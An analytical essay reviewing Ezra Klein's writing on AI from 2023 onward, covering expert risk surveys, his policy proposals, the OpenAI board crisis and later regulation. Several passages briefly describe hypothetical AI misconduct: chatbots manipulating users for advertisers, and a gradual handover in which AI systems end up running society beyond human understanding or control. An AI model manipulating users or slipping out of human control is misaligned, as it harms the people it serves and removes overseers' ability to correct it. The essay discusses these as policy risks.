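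But the two surveys measure different things. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a low response rate. They report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed answers from about 4 percent of the people they invited. AI Impacts has a decent reply to the charge of hype, since academics, who mostly have no AI product to sell, also gave a median of at least 5 percent. Grace also argues, more modestly, that even unreliable guesses disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

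Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still describing the results as "coming soon". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the broader question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent. This does not confirm the researchers' answers, because the models were probably, in Kauk's view, repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. The models' answers were also far more uniform than the researchers' had been.

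### Klein's conversations in the Bay Area

Klein used his own reporting to explain why people build something they fear, which the survey could not do. He described a community "living with an altered sense of time and consequence", whose members told him freely that they might be summoning demons. When he asked why they did it, their answers varied, but "after a few pushes", he wrote, many answered from what sounded like the AI's own perspective. They felt a responsibility to usher this new form of intelligence into the world.

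Klein's column does not name or quote any of these people or say which companies they worked for. There can be good reasons for anonymity, since an engineer who says on the record that her employer might end the world may lose her job. Still, a reader cannot tell whether "many" means five people or fifty. Pushing people past their first answer may also get a more honest one, or just the one that most interests the questioner. The conversations are decent evidence that some AI developers think this way, but poor evidence of how common the view is.

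They also concern a different group from the survey. Klein moved straight from the survey figure to the people he knew, as if authors at two academic conferences and engineers at San Francisco companies were the same population. The conference authors do not seem to share a mission to speed AI up. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent chose faster than the current rate, 35 percent chose slower and 27 percent chose the current rate.

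Four months after the column, Klein gave a less lofty explanation in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He found it "a little weird" how many people who feared AI were building it and how few had moved to Washington to stop it. He suspected that working on AI is "really cool and fun", and that worrying about it in Washington feels like exile. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that until recently these people had seen no prospect of governments taking an interest, so the companies seemed the only place to have any influence. Klein was unconvinced and said he could have told them that regulators would get involved once the systems became powerful. The same person could easily be motivated by a sense of duty, enjoyment and low expectations of government, and informal conversations are not a good way to separate these motives.

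### The forecast of rapid change in December 2026

Christiano's forecast is about the time between two stages, not when AGI will arrive, and the passage Klein quoted gives no date for the first stage. If AI's large impact began with ChatGPT, four years have passed and the world is still recognizable, so "months" was wrong and "years" is still possible. If it began in 2026, that period has only just begun. Either way, it is hard to see what could refute the forecast any time soon.

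Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected that AI would need 27 years, until about 2050, to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. He had found the proof with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

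Forecasters were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. One question used a benchmark from METR, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

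These errors all support Klein's premise about speed, but they don't show that Christiano's transformed world is coming, and the same panel did not expect it soon. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and thought this was most likely to happen around 2050. On average, the experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be comparable to electricity's, and gave an 11 percent chance to the top category, which includes the rise of humans. They may be underestimating progress again, but being off by a few months on software tasks doesn't show that they are wrong by decades about AGI.

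Some researchers reject the extrapolation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a professional society for AI, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Marcus had made a similar point to Klein. But Klein's argument, like Piper's, does not depend on the method.

### What Klein came to think

Klein himself had limited confidence in the fast case. In July 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that he still had "a fair amount of scepticism" about AGI arriving "anytime soon", and that he did not trust any view he held about how quickly AI would take off. He found the question of what might go wrong "almost unbearably speculative", but expected the first serious trouble to be banal, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. This does not contradict the column, which gave no date for AGI, but it might have surprised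 readers who came away from the column expecting an unrecognizable world within a few years.

By December 2025 he was surer that AI was transforming society and more specific about how it could go wrong. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.*, he stood by the title of his column and said that the fundamental change "has already happened, is happening". He rejected a fast takeoff because he thought the idea rested on too many stacked assumptions. He wanted people to focus first on nearer harms: children growing up with artificial companions, AI systems interviewing and monitoring workers, and job losses. He had also noticed that the argument about extinction was becoming less persuasive as people got used to AI, because those who use a chatbot to cheat on homework, or in his case to tidy a desk, find it hard to believe that the technology will kill them.

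Klein now called the danger of a slow handover to AI "extremely possible." People would give AI systems one decision after another, each reasonable, until in 20 to 40 years or less huge parts of society ran in ways that nobody understood or controlled. Klein considered this a form of existential risk even if nobody died. This scenario matches the 2022 survey question better than his own phrase about wiping out humanity did, because a comfortable population that can never take back control of its future has still been permanently and severely disempowered.

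## What policy documents and political reporting led Klein to propose

Klein's policy ideas began with the question of who would pay for chatbots. The left-wing site Portside republished his column of 26 February 2023 as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* Klein wrote that researchers ask how to make AI systems do what people want, but that a more banal alignment problem is which people the systems will serve. His example was the Bing chatbot's odd conversation with Kevin Roose. Roose wanted a good story and the chatbot gave him one, which embarrassed Microsoft. Klein expected Microsoft to fix that soon, and the chatbot would then serve Microsoft.

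Klein thought chatbots would mostly serve advertisers, because they cost a lot to run and there was a lot of money in search. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that language models suit search badly because they are "essentially trained to make up things that look like facts". Tim Hwang had argued in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* that most digital ads don't work, and worried about what would happen when advertisers found out. Klein worried instead that AI would make the ads work. A chatbot with a friendly manner and a lot of personal data could steer people towards whatever the highest-paying advertiser was selling, and scammers, political campaigns and foreign governments could use the same methods.

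Klein had little evidence that chatbots persuade people better than ordinary ads do. He quoted Roose's description of the Bing chatbot as "very persuasive and borderline manipulative", but it did not persuade Roose to leave his wife.

Klein was right about the business model. Within weeks Microsoft had confirmed that more ads were coming to its chatbot, and OpenAI brought them to ChatGPT in early 2026. Klein had said he would feel better about an assistant he paid for monthly, though he feared that ad-funded rivals would gather more data and win. OpenAI now shows ads on its free and cheapest plans but not on its more expensive ones. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) warns that chatbots could become like Google's search results, where paid placements are sometimes indistinguishable from the rest. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises concerns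 about manipulated advice on health, finances and relationships. Neither piece shows that a chatbot has manipulated its users for an advertiser.

### Three governments' plans

In his April column *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*, Klein wrote that people in the industry had told him they wanted regulation, even if it slowed them down. He compared three government proposals and found problems with each.

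The European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, explained in February that the draft set vague "essential requirements" for each tier and left standards bodies to turn them into precise rules. Klein thought the draft was too narrowly tailored to particular uses. The same language model can suggest a recipe or screen job applicants, so a law about uses can fail to regulate the model itself. European lawmakers later agreed, and the final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

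Klein thought the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had the opposite fault of being so broad that no existing AI system came close to complying, and it was not binding anyway. Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described a 73-page guide built on five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

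China's draft rules were the strictest. They required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Klein took the draft as a sign that China would hold back its own chatbots to keep control of them, which would weaken the argument that America must race. Mowshowitz read it much the same way in *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*. But the draft was weak evidence of what China would do. It ran to only 2,300 characters, and another Carnegie Endowment commentary pointed out in May that its wording left officials a lot of discretion. By July the regulators had loosened it, and the newsletter post *EU, China, US* summed up their attitude as "startup pragmatism with redlines".

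Klein's own list had five priorities: interpretability, security against model theft, evaluations and audits, liability for developers, and limits on how humanlike AI systems should seem. The last came directly from the worry about persuasion he had raised in February.

### What the public might want from AI

Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the Blueprint at the White House, came on the podcast that month. Her approach starts from rights people should have no matter what technology a company uses, such as the right to know why a system turned them down for a loan, so lawmakers can begin before anyone settles how intelligent the system is. Klein wanted to go further and ask what the public would like AI to be for. Days earlier, in the listener-questions episode, he had talked about the need for a "public vision".

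Klein took his best example from his July episode with Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, had built AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Klein told 80,000 Hours that month that nobody, as far as he knew, had "cut them a cheque" for it, while investors were pouring money into chatbots. He proposed that governments publish a list of drug discoveries and scientific problems and pay, say, a billion dollars to whoever builds an AI that solves one. He compared this to the Inflation Reduction Act, which used subsidies to make decarbonization more profitable.

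Prizes work best when judges can recognize a solution. Researchers could check protein-folding predictions against structures measured in the laboratory, but a goal such as "help children learn" would be much harder to judge. Klein himself raised the objection that time spent on narrow scientific systems would look wasted if AGI arrived soon, though he doubted it would. General-purpose models have since begun to produce new mathematics, so the choice between chatbots and science is less stark than it looked in 2023. There is still a case for public money, because companies may neglect valuable problems that have no paying customers.

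### The pause letter

Klein's interview with Kelsey Piper came out before the pause letter drew public attention, so it was not a response to the letter. In the listener-questions episode of 7 April, he discussed his "mixed feelings" about calls for a pause, according to The New York Times. He also appeared that day on *Hard Fork*, the Times technology podcast, where, according to the newspaper, he talked about failing business models and the steps government could take. In the April column, he told regulators not to fear that imperfect rules would slow the industry.

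By July Klein's view was more definite. He told 80,000 Hours that "We need to pause because we think you're going to kill everybody" would not win politically, but "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" could. He wanted AI to slow down because of standards that made the product better, as happens with nuclear power plants, which nobody in America is allowed to build by cutting corners.

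Polls complicate Klein's political judgement a little. Mowshowitz reported in April that Americans broadly supported a pause in polls. But he also cited a poll in which 46 percent were concerned about AI as a threat, compared with 62 percent for climate change, and Klein argued that public concern about the climate had gone years without producing action.

### The July proposals

Rob Wiblin took Klein through the main proposals in an interview that 80,000 Hours released on 24 July 2023.

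Klein thought supporters of an interpretability rule could win in Congress, even if the rule was so demanding that it "basically renders the major systems null and void right now". He admitted that explaining the systems might be impossible. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had heard the same warning but kept explainability in his plans. Klein's prediction that supporters could win is the least convincing of his verdicts, because a standard that no company can meet is in effect a pause, and lobbyists would surely say so. Klein himself thought Schumer was more worried about harming innovation than about neglecting safety.

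His case for liability is stronger. If Klein hits someone with his microwave, the manufacturer owes nothing, but it pays if the microwave explodes because it was badly made. The manufacturer also has to plan for a four-year-old pounding on all the buttons. Klein wanted AI developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have predicted, tested for or prevented, with courts deciding what "reasonably" means. A company would then have to test its models thoroughly enough to impress a judge. He thought the models of 2023 could not give real help with bioweapons, but that a company would plainly be negligent if it released one that could, knowing that users could get round its safeguards.

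Liability has the advantage that no official needs to understand a model before its release. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The EU has moved some way towards treating AI like the microwave in Klein's example. Its revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product.

Klein liked the idea of audits, but he had talked to some auditors and was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough. Systems that kept learning after release would be even harder to audit, because the system in use would no longer be the one that was audited. He feared "audit-washing", in which a certificate reassures people without good reason. When Wiblin said that ignorance about the models should give everyone pause, Klein agreed that it was alarming and said he didn't know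 what to tell him.

Klein wavered on licensing, which would allow only organisations that had shown they could act responsibly to train the largest models, and might restrict access to the most powerful computers to licence holders. Licensing makes sense to anyone who thinks the companies are building a weapon. But Klein expected Congress to see AI as a consumer product, and from that view licensing looks like a government-protected monopoly, because Google, Meta and Microsoft have the lawyers to get through the process and smaller firms don't.

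Klein had even more doubts about an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He argued that uranium is hard to get and enrich, and the world saw at Hiroshima what nuclear weapons do, yet North Korea and Pakistan still got the bomb. If Brazil wanted its own advanced AI, he asked, "are we going to bomb Brazil?" His comparison is fair about the difficulty of enforcement, but it passes too quickly over the materials AI requires. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make, so governments can count the chips.

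He had no such hesitation about public research. He wanted governments to spend heavily on AI, with a good share going to safety and interpretability, and to hire about 300 excellent experts. He reasoned that institutions take years to build and can change direction later. He disliked the label "Manhattan Project for AI safety" because he thought most people did not believe they needed one. Wiblin worried that the money would make AI more powerful. Klein replied that Congress writes the purpose of research money into the law that provides it. Britain came closest to his idea when it turned its AI taskforce into a permanent safety institute that November.

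### Who was talking to Washington

Klein most sharply criticized people who shared his worries about AI. His friends in the AI safety community told him that humanity might die out, but when he asked what they thought of Nelson's work, they said "Who?" They had not read Schumer's speech on AI and did not know of Ted Lieu, a congressman working on AI. Wiblin gave a similar answer when Klein asked whose proposal in Congress he liked best, saying he wasn't following American policy closely enough to know.

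This mattered, Klein argued, because policymaking depends on personal relationships, and on most issues "it's like seven people end up mattering". If safety advocates didn't find those people, the seven would get their information from Sam Altman and Hassabis. A think-tank report might have only seven readers, but it has succeeded if five of them are congressional staff working on the bill. He recalled a crypto nonprofit with perhaps a dozen employees that suddenly became important when Congress fought over crypto, because it was already in Washington.

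Wiblin replied that people had until recently expected nothing from government, but admitted that this pessimism was "a massive blunder". His better defence was that if AI improves very fast, Congress will be too slow and decisions inside the companies will matter most, so it makes sense for some worried people to work there. Klein also said that effective altruism had a blind spot about capitalism and was uncomfortable criticizing business models and wealthy people. Wiblin answered that many people in the movement already blamed competition between companies for the danger. Klein accepted that they now recognized this competition, but still thought they neglected how companies would make money.

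To show that policy work pays off, Klein said that Schumer had given his speech at CSET, a Georgetown research centre that effective altruists had helped fund. 80,000 Hours inserted a correction, since Schumer had actually spoken at CSIS, a different think tank with a similar name. The speech is therefore not evidence of CSET's influence, though CSET may well have had some.

### OpenAI's board

Klein had told Wiblin that Altman would not keep his job for long if he announced that AI had gone too far, because investors and parent companies now drove many of the decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, rather than its investors, dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him, nearly all the staff threatened to follow, and he was back in his job within five days.

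In *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess*, Klein concluded that the company had no off switch. OpenAI had given its board the power to stop the company if safety required it, but employees and investors' money could go elsewhere. He did not claim that the board was right to dismiss Altman, and the board never made a public case that it had acted to prevent a disaster. The crisis is good evidence that a board cannot easily overrule its staff and its largest investor, though the staff and investor might have behaved differently if the board had shown them a dangerous system. Klein saw the crisis as another reason to want rules from outside the company.

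### How his predictions turned out

Klein expected a nervous Congress to legislate after the first ordinary but visible failure. Political scientists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for this pattern, in which nothing happens for years and then a shock makes new laws possible.

The closest match to Klein's proposals was a California law passed in 2025, after parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. It requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about killing themselves. Congress addressed a narrower harm that year by requiring websites to take down intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Schumer's forums, which Klein had urged safety advocates to take part in, ended in a list of recommendations, and Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced models when Klein returned to the subject in April 2026.

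Presidents did more, but successors can undo their orders. In July 2023 the White House got seven companies to promise outside testing and better security, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #22*. Biden's executive order that October gave more than 50 federal entities over 100 tasks, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Trump's later orders, which removed barriers to AI development and cleared the way for new infrastructure.

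The strongest rules passed without a disaster to prompt them. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, three years after the first draft. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August, though the EU has begun simplifying the law. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines such incidents only for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require disclosure, and none requires the interpretability that Klein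 thought Congress might demand.

In March 2025, Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Klein said that people close to the subject expected AGI within a couple of years, much sooner than he had found believable in 2023. Buchanan stressed how much the government still had to do to prepare.

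The other guest was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), he and Klein discussed a political fund, backed by co-founders of Palantir and OpenAI, that was spending millions to defeat him. Klein had warned in February 2023 that if government waited too long, the winners of the AI boom would have the money and the users to resist regulation. That warning has proved more accurate than his prediction about Congress. Klein also looks a little trusting in his April column, because the engineers who told him they wanted rules may have been sincere but did not control the political money.

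### Did anyone in power listen?

There is no documented case of a lawmaker changing a bill or a vote because of Klein's work on AI. He told Wiblin he had been around the conversations in which people warned Schumer about explainability, but that access doesn't show that he influenced Schumer, who kept explainability in his plans for his own reasons.

His effect on other journalists is easier to see. Casey Newton, who co-hosts *Hard Fork*, discussed Klein's February argument in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, written days after the pause letter drew wide attention. Newton called it one of several "good and necessary criticisms" of the letter's focus on speed, but still sided with the letter. Klein's example seems not to have spread far among liberals more widely, since Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* still argues that the left has largely refused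 to engage with AI.

Klein would probably not have expected his columns to get Congress to act by themselves. He told Wiblin that heavy news coverage can make a law less likely, because an issue becomes harder to settle as it becomes more polarizing. A special committee working quietly would have encouraged him more. He gave immigration as an example of how a prominent cause may still not succeed.
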